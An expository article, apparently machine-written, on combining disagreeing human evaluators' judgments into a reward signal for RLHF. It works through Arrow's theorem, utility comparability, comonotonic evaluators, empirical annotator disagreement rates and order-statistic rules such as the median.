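# Combining different people's evaluations into one training signal without measuring their utilities

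## Many evaluators, one score: the problem and its basic terms

In AI training, preference aggregation is the step that turns many people's judgments into one signal from which a model can learn. Developers of language models pay people to compare or grade the models' answers. These people often disagree, but the usual training methods need a single number for each answer. The general problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group whose members want different things can reach a common ranking or decision. French mathematicians began that study in the late eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Much of the theory concerns what information about people's preferences is available. Most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, but few can reliably put a number on how strongly they prefer it, and there is no agreed way to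 compare strength of preference between people. The question is how good a training signal a developer can build without such numbers.

### From judgments to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The model writes fluently but also reproduces whatever was in that text, including harmful material. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps. First, people, here called evaluators, rank several of the model's answers to a prompt by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several evaluators have judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer fits a reward model, a second learned function that scores any answer, including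 those no evaluator has seen. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

In symbols, fix a prompt and let $P(x \succ y)$ be the share of evaluators who prefer answer $x$ to answer $y$. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set it out, the developer looks for scores $r$ such that

$$P(x \succ y) = F\big(r(x) - r(y)\big),$$

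where $F$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. (The usual choice of $F$ gives the Bradley–Terry model, which has a section of its own.) The larger the majority for $x$, the larger the gap between the two scores. The trained model, or policy, is a probability distribution $\pi$ over answers, and training chooses it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

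The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When $\beta$ is large, the penalty is weak, and a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability from one answer to another. A small error in combining the evaluators' judgments may therefore change the model's behaviour substantially.

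A developer can easily skip the second of Coyne's steps by pooling everyone's comparisons and fitting the reward model to the pool. The fitting procedure then combines the evaluations, though nobody has chosen a rule for how it should. Halpern and colleagues start from the point that when evaluators really disagree, fitting a reward settles the disagreement as well as estimating a statistical model. The same is true of some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, that train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

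According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods still assume that all the comparisons come from one underlying reward function and treat disagreement as noise. A common refinement gives each evaluator a reliability parameter. In the version described in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a higher value means that the evaluator's choices track the shared reward more closely. This allows some evaluators to be more careless than others, but still assumes that they all want the same thing.

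### Error and difference of values

Whether disagreement between evaluators counts as noise depends on what they disagree about. If two evaluators disagree about the year a treaty came into force, at least one of them is mistaken, and asking more people should help. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) summarises, gives conditions under which it does: if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If two evaluators disagree about whether a joke goes too far, there may be no mistake to correct. Asking a thousand more people will give a more exact estimate of how opinion is split but won't reduce the disagreement.

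Coyne distinguishes three roles that evaluators can play, and the role determines what a developer should do when evaluators disagree.

In the role he calls extension, evaluators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI wrote of its 2022 InstructGPT project: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Agreeing with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time counted against candidates for the evaluator role. On this view, a dissenting evaluator has misjudged what the designers want, and the designers may simply overrule the judgment.

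Evaluators can also supply evidence, and Coyne distinguishes two kinds. The evidence may concern a fact, such as whether an answer is true. Expertise then matters, and a majority verdict can be a sensible summary. Or the evidence may concern what the community thinks, as in an opinion poll. The finding is then how opinion divides, so a developer who reduces a 60 to 40 split to a plain "yes" discards it.

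The last role is authority. Evaluators who are a representative sample of the public act as a sort of "mini-legislature". Their judgments bind the developer because of who the evaluators are, whether or not they have detected anything. As in a parliament, agreement among them is not a sign of quality. How to combine their judgments becomes a question of fairness. Coyne mentions majority rule as the natural starting point but leaves the choice of rule to further moral argument.

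Aggregation is hardest where evaluators have authority or speak for a divided community. Under extension, or with evidence about facts, there is one right answer behind the judgments and the task is to estimate it. A dataset seldom shows which situation the developer is in. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studies hate-speech labels from three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference in people's standards or one person misreading the post. InstructGPT's evaluators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an evaluator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Some recorded disagreement therefore probably comes from people answering different questions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds ambiguity in the text itself to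 the list of causes, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many responses express no real preference at all. These are serious worries about the data, but they are separate from the problem of aggregation, which would remain even if every evaluator had firm views and reported them perfectly.

### Five evaluators, three answers

The remaining terms are easier to define with a small example. Five evaluators grade three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt, and a higher grade is better.

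| Answer | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Evaluator 4 | Evaluator 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Evaluators 1, 2 and 3 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. Evaluators 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. All five agree only that B is better than C. Unanimity, the requirement that one answer rank above another if every evaluator prefers it, therefore places B above C in the combined ranking but does not determine where A goes.

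### What the grades can mean

The table contains more information than two rankings, but how much more depends on how one interprets the numbers. For each interpretation, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, specify which changes of scale preserve the numbers' meaning and so must leave the collective ranking unchanged. Here $u$ is an evaluator's number for an answer, and $\phi$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have a subscript $i$ where they may differ between evaluators. Every $\phi$ is strictly increasing and every $\beta$ is positive.

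| Meaning of the numbers | Permitted change of $u$ | A statement that survives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison between evaluators | $\phi_i(u)$ | Evaluator 1 puts A above B |
| Cardinal, no comparison between evaluators | $\alpha_i + \beta_i u$ | For evaluator 1, the gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B |
| Level comparability | $\phi(u)$ | Evaluator 1 grades A higher than evaluator 4 grades C |
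| Unit comparability | $\alpha_i + \beta u$ | Going from C to A gains evaluator 1 three times what it costs evaluator 4 |
| Level and unit comparability | $\alpha + \beta u$ | All of the above |

Ordinal information records only order, so evaluator 4's grades of 1, 5 and 2 are equivalent to 1, 100 and 2. Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's grades. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, where converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both but preserves the ratio of one interval to another. Cardinal utility alone doesn't let us compare one person's grades with another's.

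Neither level comparability nor unit comparability implies the other. Squaring every grade in the table preserves all comparisons of level, because it applies the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. For example, evaluator 1's grade for A goes from 4 to 16 and evaluator 4's grade for C goes from 2 to 4, so evaluator 1's is still higher. But squaring does not preserve comparisons of gain and loss. Evaluator 1's gap between A and B and evaluator 4's gap between C and A were both one point, and they become 7 and 3. Adding 10 to all of evaluator 4's original grades, on the other hand, leaves every gap unchanged but raises evaluator 4's grade for A from 1 to 11, above evaluator 1's 4.

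The difference matters because familiar rules require different kinds of comparison between people. Ranking answers by the lowest grade that anyone gives them requires comparable levels, as Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, while adding up utilities requires comparable units. A developer who averages raw grades assumes that one point from one person is worth one point from another. That assumption may be harmless, but collecting more grades will not test it.

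For much of the twentieth century, economists thought that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific content. Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and Arrow adopted this view. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) replies that such comparisons can be partial. Few people would hesitate to accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, and they can accept this without assuming an exact rate for converting one person's utility into another's.

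### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's own setting is the first row of that table: each evaluator supplies an ordering, and nothing else counts. He asked which aggregation rules, meaning procedures that turn any list of such orderings into one collective ranking, satisfy some modest-looking conditions. In the modern statement there are five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever orderings the evaluators turn out to have.
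- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Unanimity: if every evaluator strictly prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ ranks above $y$.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single evaluator whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how the evaluators rank those two, and not on where they put any third answer.

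Arrow proved that with three or more answers no rule meets all five. Any rule that satisfies the other four has a dictator.

Orderings alone cause the trouble because a rule cannot use them to weigh one person's preference against another's. Evaluator 1 prefers A to B and evaluator 4 prefers B to A, but a developer cannot tell from the two orderings whose preference is stronger or who would be worse off. Evaluator 4 puts C between B and A, which might faintly suggest a wide gap, but under independence the rule cannot use that information. It can use only which evaluators prefer A and which prefer B. The obvious approach is to count the evaluators on each side, but this can produce a circle, as a later section shows. When a rule makes one evaluator a dictator, he gets his way for no reason "but his name", as d'Aspremont and Gevers remark.

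Cardinal utilities that can't be compared between people add nothing to ordinal ones if a rule must satisfy independence, meaning that it ranks two answers using only the evaluators' utilities for those two. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument for this. If an evaluator has different utilities $u$ and $v$ for two answers, the ordinal view permits applying any increasing function $\phi$ to them. The straight line through $(u, \phi(u))$ and $(v, \phi(v))$ slopes upward, so it is a change of scale that the cardinal view also permits, and it gives the same two new numbers. Measuring how strongly each evaluator feels, one evaluator at a time, therefore doesn't help unless the developer also gives up independence or finds a way to compare people.

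Sen reports that ordinal comparisons of level between people are enough to escape the impossibility result, without any measurement of the gaps between levels. The other ways out use only each person's ordering and give up one of the conditions. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual conclusion that independence must be dropped. A developer can also drop the requirement that the rule handle every possible set of orderings, if there is reason to think that the evaluators' orderings have some structure. But a developer who insists on a reward model cannot drop the social ordering condition, because a reward model gives each answer a number and numbers always form a ranking. If the model uses orderings alone, one of the other four conditions must therefore fail.

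### Comonotonicity and its two uses

The simplest structure that orderings can have is the absence of direct conflict, and the technical name for it is comonotonicity. Two functions $f$ and $g$ on the same set are comonotonic if, for every pair $x$ and $y$ in the set,

$$[f(x)-f(y)]\,[g(x)-g(y)] \ge 0.$$

The product of the two differences is negative only when one function rises from $y$ to $x$ while the other falls. Comonotonic functions never do this, although one may stay level while the other changes. Only the sign of the product matters, not the sizes of the differences.

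Two quite different literatures apply this definition to evaluators and answers, and their results are easy to confuse. One compares the columns of the grade table, and the other compares the rows.

When we compare columns, $f$ and $g$ are two evaluators, and $x$ and $y$ are answers. Two evaluators are comonotonic if they never strictly rank two answers in opposite order. Evaluators 1 and 2 are comonotonic because their columns are identical. Evaluators 1 and 4 are not, because the product for answers A and B is negative: $(4-3)(1-5) = -4$.

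When we compare rows, $f$ and $g$ are two answers, each with its list of five grades, and $x$ and $y$ are evaluators. The lists for B and C are comonotonic. Evaluators 4 and 5 grade B higher than the other three do, and they also grade C higher, so the product for evaluators 1 and 4 is $(3-5)(1-2) = 2$. The lists for A and B are not comonotonic, since the same two evaluators give $(4-1)(3-5) = -6$. Comonotonicity depends on which evaluators grade each answer higher, and the lists for B and C can be comonotonic even though evaluators 1 and 4 disagree strongly about A.

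The two uses also need different information. Whether two evaluators are comonotonic depends only on each one's own ordering, so each can change scale freely without affecting it. Checking whether two score lists are comonotonic requires comparing one person's grade with another's, which makes sense only if levels are comparable. Suppose evaluators 4 and 5 keep the same opinions but write 2.5 wherever they used to write 5. Their rankings are still B, C, A, but B's list is now 3, 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5 and C's is 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, so the two lists are no longer comonotonic.

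## Evaluators who never rank two answers in opposite order

If every two evaluators are comonotonic, a developer hardly has to choose an aggregation rule, because a very wide class of rules gives the same ranking. To put this exactly, let $u_i(x)$ be evaluator $i$'s number for answer $x$, and suppose that the developer ranks answers by

$$W(x) = f\big(u_1(x), \dots, u_n(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is strictly increasing: it rises whenever at least one of the $n$ numbers rises and none falls. A sum has this property, and so does a weighted sum with positive weights. The result is that every such $f$ ranks the answers in the same way.

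To prove this, take any two answers $x$ and $y$. If one evaluator strictly preferred $x$ and another strictly preferred $y$, the two would not be comonotonic. So everyone with a strict preference between the answers prefers the same one. If that answer is $x$, at least one evaluator gives $x$ a higher number than $y$ and none gives it a lower one, so $W(x) > W(y)$. If nobody has a strict preference, each evaluator gives both answers the same number, so $W(x) = W(y)$. Either way, the outcome depends only on the evaluators' orderings. Each evaluator could stretch or squeeze their own scale without changing it, so the developer needs neither cardinal utilities nor any comparison between people.

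The minimum and the median are not strictly increasing, since they can stay the same when one evaluator's grade rises. When evaluators never rank two answers in opposite order, the minimum and the median can tie two answers that a sum ranks strictly, but they never reverse the sum's ranking.

Arrow's theorem is no obstacle here, because it concerns rules that must handle every possible set of orderings. Each of these evaluators technically meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, since the combined ranking always follows their strict preferences, but this is harmless because no other evaluator has the opposite preference.

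The condition is demanding, though, because evaluators who are never indifferent between two answers are comonotonic only if their rankings are identical. Rankings can differ a little when evaluators are indifferent between some answers. For example, if one evaluator grades A, B and C as 2, 1, 1 and another grades them 2, 2, 1, neither separates all three answers, but together they put A above B and B above C.

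Indifference also makes comonotonicity intransitive. *Comonotonicity and Choquet integrals of Hermitian operators and their applications* (Vourdas, 2016) notes that a constant function is comonotonic with every other function. In the running example, an evaluator who gives all three answers a 3 is therefore comonotonic with both evaluator 1 and evaluator 4, although those two disagree about A. So a developer can't vet a pool by comparing everyone with one trusted evaluator. The developer has to compare every pair of evaluators or, equivalently, check each pair of answers for evaluators who rank them in opposite orders.

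### Why the ranking does not fix the trained policy

Suppose the evaluators pass this test and all rank A, B, C from best to worst. The developer still needs a number for each answer, and the usual kind of training is sensitive to the gaps between the numbers. The objective from the previous section, average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base policy, can take another form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}}{Z}.$$

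Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Only the last term on the right depends on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and for any two answers

$$\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi^*(y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(x)-r(y))}.$$

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing $\beta$, which the developer sets anyway. But the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards do affect the policy. The table shows this for two lists of rewards with the same order, using $\beta = 1$ and a base policy that gives each answer a probability of one third. The last row shows a different procedure, in which the developer draws four answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with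 the highest score.

| Procedure | Rewards for A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the penalty | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Training with the penalty | 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Best of four samples | Either list | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to order answers correctly, because its purpose is to identify good ones. This is true for picking the best of several samples, where any increasing change to the scores doesn't change the choice, but not for training with the penalty. Methods that recover only an order, such as the estimator that Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose in *The Sign Estimator*, are therefore better suited to picking the best sample.

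Pairwise comparisons from evaluators who all agree also contain no information about the size of the gaps between scores, even though the ranking is easiest to find in this case. If everyone prefers A to B, the model should predict that preference with probability 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1. The fitting procedure therefore pushes the two scores apart until something unrelated to the evaluators stops it, such as the end of the training run.

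Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) propose setting the gaps by how many people agree. In *Beyond the Binary*, they add a margin to the training loss, so that the reward model has to score the preferred answer further above the other when agreement is greater. The margin is 1 if all the judges choose the same answer and 0 if they split evenly. To avoid the cost of collecting new human judgments, they used a language model to generate ten synthetic ones per comparison. They then asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and on prompts with a single correct answer it stayed at 0.80. This is a modest gain in predicting how opinion divides. The margin is a poor measure of strength of preference,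 however, because a hundred people can all slightly prefer one answer to another. For comonotonic evaluators with strict preferences, it equals 1 for every pair, so it doesn't distinguish a wide gap from a narrow one.

### Agreement about answers, disagreement about gambles

The gaps between utilities also affect the evaluators' own choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two people both rank A above B and B above C, and each can have either B for certain or an even chance of A or C. One may take B and the other the gamble, and we can't tell from their rankings who will choose which. In expected utility theory, the standard account of such choices, a person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. If someone's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1.9 and 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 1, so they would take B. Someone whose utility for B was only 0.1, with the others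 unchanged, would take the gamble.

A trained policy is itself a gamble, because the user gets an answer drawn at random. Two evaluators who rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore disagree about which model to release. For the two policies in the table that were trained with the penalty, an evaluator with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 expects 1.58 from the first and 1.42 from the second, while an evaluator with utilities of 2, 1.9 and 0 expects 1.80 from the first and 1.82 from the second.

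Attitudes to risk may be much harder to combine than rankings. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, starts from two requirements that look mild. If everybody prefers one gamble to another, society should too, and if every individual becomes more risk-averse, so should society. A person who becomes more risk-averse still rejects every gamble they would have rejected before in favour of a given sure outcome, and perhaps rejects some others. This definition assumes that their ranking of the sure outcomes hasn't changed.

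Hayashi proves that a rule meeting both requirements has to copy one person. For each combination of individual rankings over sure outcomes, there is a single individual whose preferences over gambles become society's, whatever the other people's attitudes to risk. This individual may differ from one combination of rankings to another. The proof assumes that an outcome gives each person a bundle of goods, and that people care only about their own bundle, always want more, and are either risk-averse or risk-neutral. It also assumes that individuals and society all follow expected utility theory.

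The two requirements are in tension. The first makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, by a theorem of John Harsanyi's discussed in a later section. The second implies that society's ranking of sure outcomes depends only on how individuals rank them. Suppose two sets of individuals rank sure outcomes identically but differ in their attitudes to risk. Hayashi's assumptions guarantee a third set who are more risk-averse than both, or less risk-averse than both. By the second requirement, replacing either of the first two sets with the third shifts society's attitude to risk in the same direction. Such a shift never alters the ranking of sure outcomes, so all three societies rank them alike.

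If two people have positive weights, a weighted sum of utilities can reverse society's ranking even when neither person's ranking of sure amounts changes. Suppose two people share some money, and the choice is between giving them 8 and 1 and giving them 4 each. If each person's utility equals the amount received, the totals are 9 and 8, so society prefers the unequal split. If each person is more risk-averse and has a utility equal to the square root of the amount, the totals are 3.83 and 4, so society prefers the equal split. Both people prefer more money to less in either case. A weighted sum can prevent this kind of reversal only by giving all the weight to one person.

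This result applies less to evaluators of a model's answers than it may seem to. Hayashi notes that the argument extends to goods that everyone shares as long as there is at least one private good, something that one person can have more of at another's expense. Evaluators who grade a common set of answers have no private good. If they also never rank two answers in opposite order, the contradiction in the proof never arises, because every weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights ranks the sure answers in the same way. When everyone ranks three answers A, B, C, rescaling each person's utilities so that A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, then averaging them, meets both requirements without copying any one evaluator. A more risk-averse evaluator has a higher utility for B, so if all the evaluators become more risk-averse, the average for B rises. With four or more answers, this average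 can break the second requirement, because it can become more tolerant of some gambles even though no evaluator has. Hayashi's theorem doesn't settle whether some other rule would do better.

The theorem matters more for a system that divides a resource among users who each care about their own share. Hayashi sees two options in such cases. Society can let people's attitudes to risk influence how it ranks even outcomes that involve no risk, as economists already do in the theory of optimal taxation. Or it can stop treating attitudes to risk as a matter of taste for which individuals are responsible, and then it need not follow a unanimous preference for a gamble.

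### How often real evaluators disagree

Real pools of evaluators are rarely comonotonic, but the published figures come from quite different study designs, and some datasets can't provide a figure. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, 1,500 people from many countries filled in a survey, and 1,396 of them then talked with language models and rated the answers. The project deliberately sought controversial and value-laden subjects, on which people are likely to disagree. But each participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same answers, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out.

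In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously included only each item's combined judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people graded each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's two grades serves as their preference. Evaluators preferred different answers in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These counts leave out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Comonotonicity rules out slight opposite preferences as well, so the share of pairs that violate it is probably higher. In 11 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one evaluator who found it significantly better.

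A prompt with four answers has six pairs. If evaluators disputed each pair independently at the MultiPref rate, only about one such prompt in twenty would have no disputes. The true share is higher because disputes must cluster on contentious prompts, but a developer still can't expect whole sets of answers to pass the test very often.

*Whose Gold?* uses the same MultiPref judgments and reports a higher figure. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts evaluated each pair, and the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 percent of the pairs. Only 27.6 percent of the pairs had agreement within both groups. The crowdworkers and the experts nevertheless ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order, so disagreements about single answers can evidently cancel out when models are ranked overall. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know which model is better overall,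 but much less so for someone training a model on the single comparisons.

Agreement seems to be higher when the question is narrower. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected judgments on how AI agents handle private information, covering 1,350 pairs of answers with an average of between two and three evaluators per pair. Two evaluators of the same pair agreed on the better answer 78.1 percent of the time. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues' *CoVal* (2026), an OpenAI project, instead used prompts chosen because people's values differ. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts and wrote down what a good answer should do. For one question about polygyny in Senegal, some wanted no moral or religious commentary and others wanted the relevant Islamic context. In a follow-up study, scores based on these written criteria matched the crowd's average order on about three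 quarters of pairs, but matched individual participants' choices only a little over 60 percent of the time.

All these rates depend on which answers people get to compare. Evaluators who are comonotonic on one set of answers are comonotonic on any part of it, but a single additional answer can divide them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they preferred answers to express, for example traditional or secular ones. Nearly all of the 21 language models they tested leaned the same way. When they drew four answers from one model, none of the four expressed traditional values in 60 to 80 percent of cases, and the same was true of values that stress physical and economic security. Evaluators may therefore appear to agree because the answer that would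 have divided them was missing. Their dataset of 233,319 comparisons has deliberately varied answers and includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten evaluators each, so it is better suited than PRISM to measuring disagreement.

Some of the recorded disagreement is inconsistency within a single person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, though this is a tiny sample. Suppose that everyone has a fixed preference and that each judgment independently matches it four times in five. Two judgments by the same person then agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and so do the judgments of two people with identical preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also finds that people in PRISM and a second dataset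 often scored very similar answers at least 15 points apart, and describes this as routine behaviour for a typical evaluator. A rate of disagreement between people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people disagree with themselves.

The form of the question also affects disagreement. In the Malaysian study *Hidden Consensus*, three people judged three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted two or more answers. Forcing evaluators to choose between two acceptable answers may well produce disagreements they regard as minor.

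### The pairs that nobody disputes

Part of the result still holds when the evaluators are not comonotonic. We say that $x$ beats $y$ without dispute if at least one evaluator strictly prefers $x$ and none strictly prefers $y$. The proof at the start of this section applies to each such pair separately, so every strictly increasing rule puts $x$ above $y$. For any other pair on which someone has a strict preference, some evaluators strictly prefer $x$ and others strictly prefer $y$. A weighted sum then puts $x$ first if it gives enough weight to the first group, and $y$ first if it gives enough weight to the second. The undisputed pairs are therefore exactly those whose order doesn't depend on the developer's choice of rule.

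These pairs form a transitive ranking. If nobody ranks $y$ above $x$ and nobody ranks $z$ above $y$, then nobody ranks $z$ above $x$, and whoever strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ also strictly prefers $x$ to $z$. But the ranking is usually incomplete. In the running example, it contains only "B over C".

Evaluators seldom judge every pair, so a developer may want to infer the missing comparisons by chaining together the ones they made. *The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) treats each vote as an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one. If the votes don't conflict, $x$ ranks above $y$ whenever a path of arrows leads from $x$ to $y$. If they do conflict, the method first removes votes that cancel one another out around closed loops. Chaining can misrepresent evaluators when the votes come from different people. If one person preferred $x$ to $y$ and another preferred $y$ to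 $z$, chaining ranks $x$ above $z$, even though both might have preferred $z$ to $x$ if asked.

A common approach is to drop disputed pairs from the training data. The public version of HelpSteer2, for instance, leaves out the samples with the most disagreement. But whether a pair counts as disputed depends heavily on how many people judged it. With one evaluator per pair, as in PRISM, no pair is disputed. If one person in ten prefers the less popular answer, a group of four evaluators will include no dissenter about 66 percent of the time, and a group of ten about 35 percent. Careless or wavering judgments also remove pairs on which people really agree. If four evaluators share a preference but each one's judgment matches it only four times in five, they will all choose the same answer only 41 percent of the time.

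Dropping disputed pairs also leaves less evidence about how long an answer should be, although the trained model will still produce answers of some length. Zhang and colleagues traced the disagreement at least partly to the length and detail of the answers in 38 percent of the disputed pairs they examined from MultiPref and 44 percent of those from HelpSteer2.

In the running example, a reward model trained only on "B over C" still gives A a score that depends on how A happens to resemble answers in the rest of the data. The developer can't mark A as tied with both B and C, because that would make B and C equal, and all five evaluators prefer B to C. Disputes are also hard to detect from the scores. *Diverging Preferences* reports on a reward model that learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined grades. Its scores for the two answers differed on average by 1.57 points where evaluators agreed,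 1.22 where they disagreed, and 1.34 where there were significant preferences on both sides. That model's training data included disputed pairs, so this doesn't directly test filtering, but it shows that a reward model can score one answer clearly above the other even when evaluators disagree. To place A deliberately, the developer has to overrule some of the evaluators or ask them for more than an ordering.

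## Grades on a shared ordinal scale: the median and its relatives

Asking evaluators for grades is one way to get more than an ordering from them, but averaging the grades can make the ranking depend on which numbers the developer assigns to them. In the running example, A gets 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and B gets 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, so A averages 2.8 and B averages 3.8. Suppose the evaluators see only words, such as "good" for 4 and "excellent" for 5, and the developer stores these two grades as 10 and 11 instead. If the evaluators choose the same words as before, A now averages 6.4 and B averages 6.2, which puts A first.

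The order changes because an average depends on the distances between grades. With the original numbers, evaluators 1, 2 and 3 each grade A one point above B, while evaluators 4 and 5 each grade it four points below B. With the new numbers, these differences become seven points and ten points. Averaging therefore makes sense only if the numbers measure cardinal utility and a point is worth the same to every evaluator. The medians are 4 for A and 3 for B with the original numbers, and 10 and 3 with the new ones. A stays ahead because finding the middle grade requires only the order of the grades.

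### Rules that survive relabelling

Suppose that the grades have level comparability, so that one person's 4 is higher than another's 3, but no further meaning. The developer may then relabel them freely, as long as the new labels keep the same order and apply to everyone. Let $F$ be a rule that turns an answer's list of grades into one number. $F$ is comparison meaningful if relabelling never changes how it orders two answers:

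$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) \le F(x'_1,\dots,x'_n) \iff F(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)) \le F(\phi(x'_1),\dots,\phi(x'_n))$$

for all lists of grades $x$ and $x'$ and every increasing one-to-one map $\phi$ of the scale onto itself.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the rules that meet this condition. Its central theorem, which Orlov proved in 1981, assumes that the rule is also symmetric (exchanging two evaluators' grades doesn't change the result), continuous (a small enough change in the grades changes the result only slightly) and internal (the result lies between the lowest and highest grade). The only such rules are the order statistics: the lowest grade, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest.

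| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 1 | 3 | 1 | B first, A and C tied |
| Second lowest | 1 | 3 | 1 | B first, A and C tied |
| Median | 4 | 3 | 1 | A, B, C |
| Second highest | 4 | 5 | 2 | B, A, C |
| Highest grade | 4 | 5 | 2 | B, A, C |

Of the five, only the median puts A first, so the theorem still leaves the developer an important choice. Marichal (2002), in *On Order Invariant Synthesizing Functions*, gives one reason to choose the median when the number of evaluators is odd. If the developer asks how bad each answer is instead of how good, the scale is reversed. The second-lowest grade becomes the second highest, and only the median stays in the same position. A developer who thinks the direction of the question shouldn't matter must therefore use the median.

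The proof of Orlov's theorem has three steps. Let $m$ be the rule's result for a list $x$. If everyone had given the grade $m$, the result would also have been $m$, because the rule is internal. The list $x$ and the list $m, \dots, m$ therefore tie, and they must still tie after any relabelling. Since the second list now gives $\phi(m)$, so does the first:

$$F(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)) = \phi\big(F(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big).$$

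Next, $m$ must always be one of the evaluators' grades. Suppose the grades are 3 and 5 and the rule gives 4, as the mean does. If we relabel the scale so that 3 and 5 stay where they are but 4 moves to 4.5, the list doesn't change, so the result must still be 4. But by the equation it must now be 4.5, which is a contradiction.

Finally, if no two grades in a list are equal, any other list with the evaluators in the same order is a relabelling of it, so the rule picks the same evaluator in both. By symmetry, it must pick the same position, say the third lowest, whichever evaluator is there. Lists with equal grades are limits of lists without them, so by continuity the result holds for them too.

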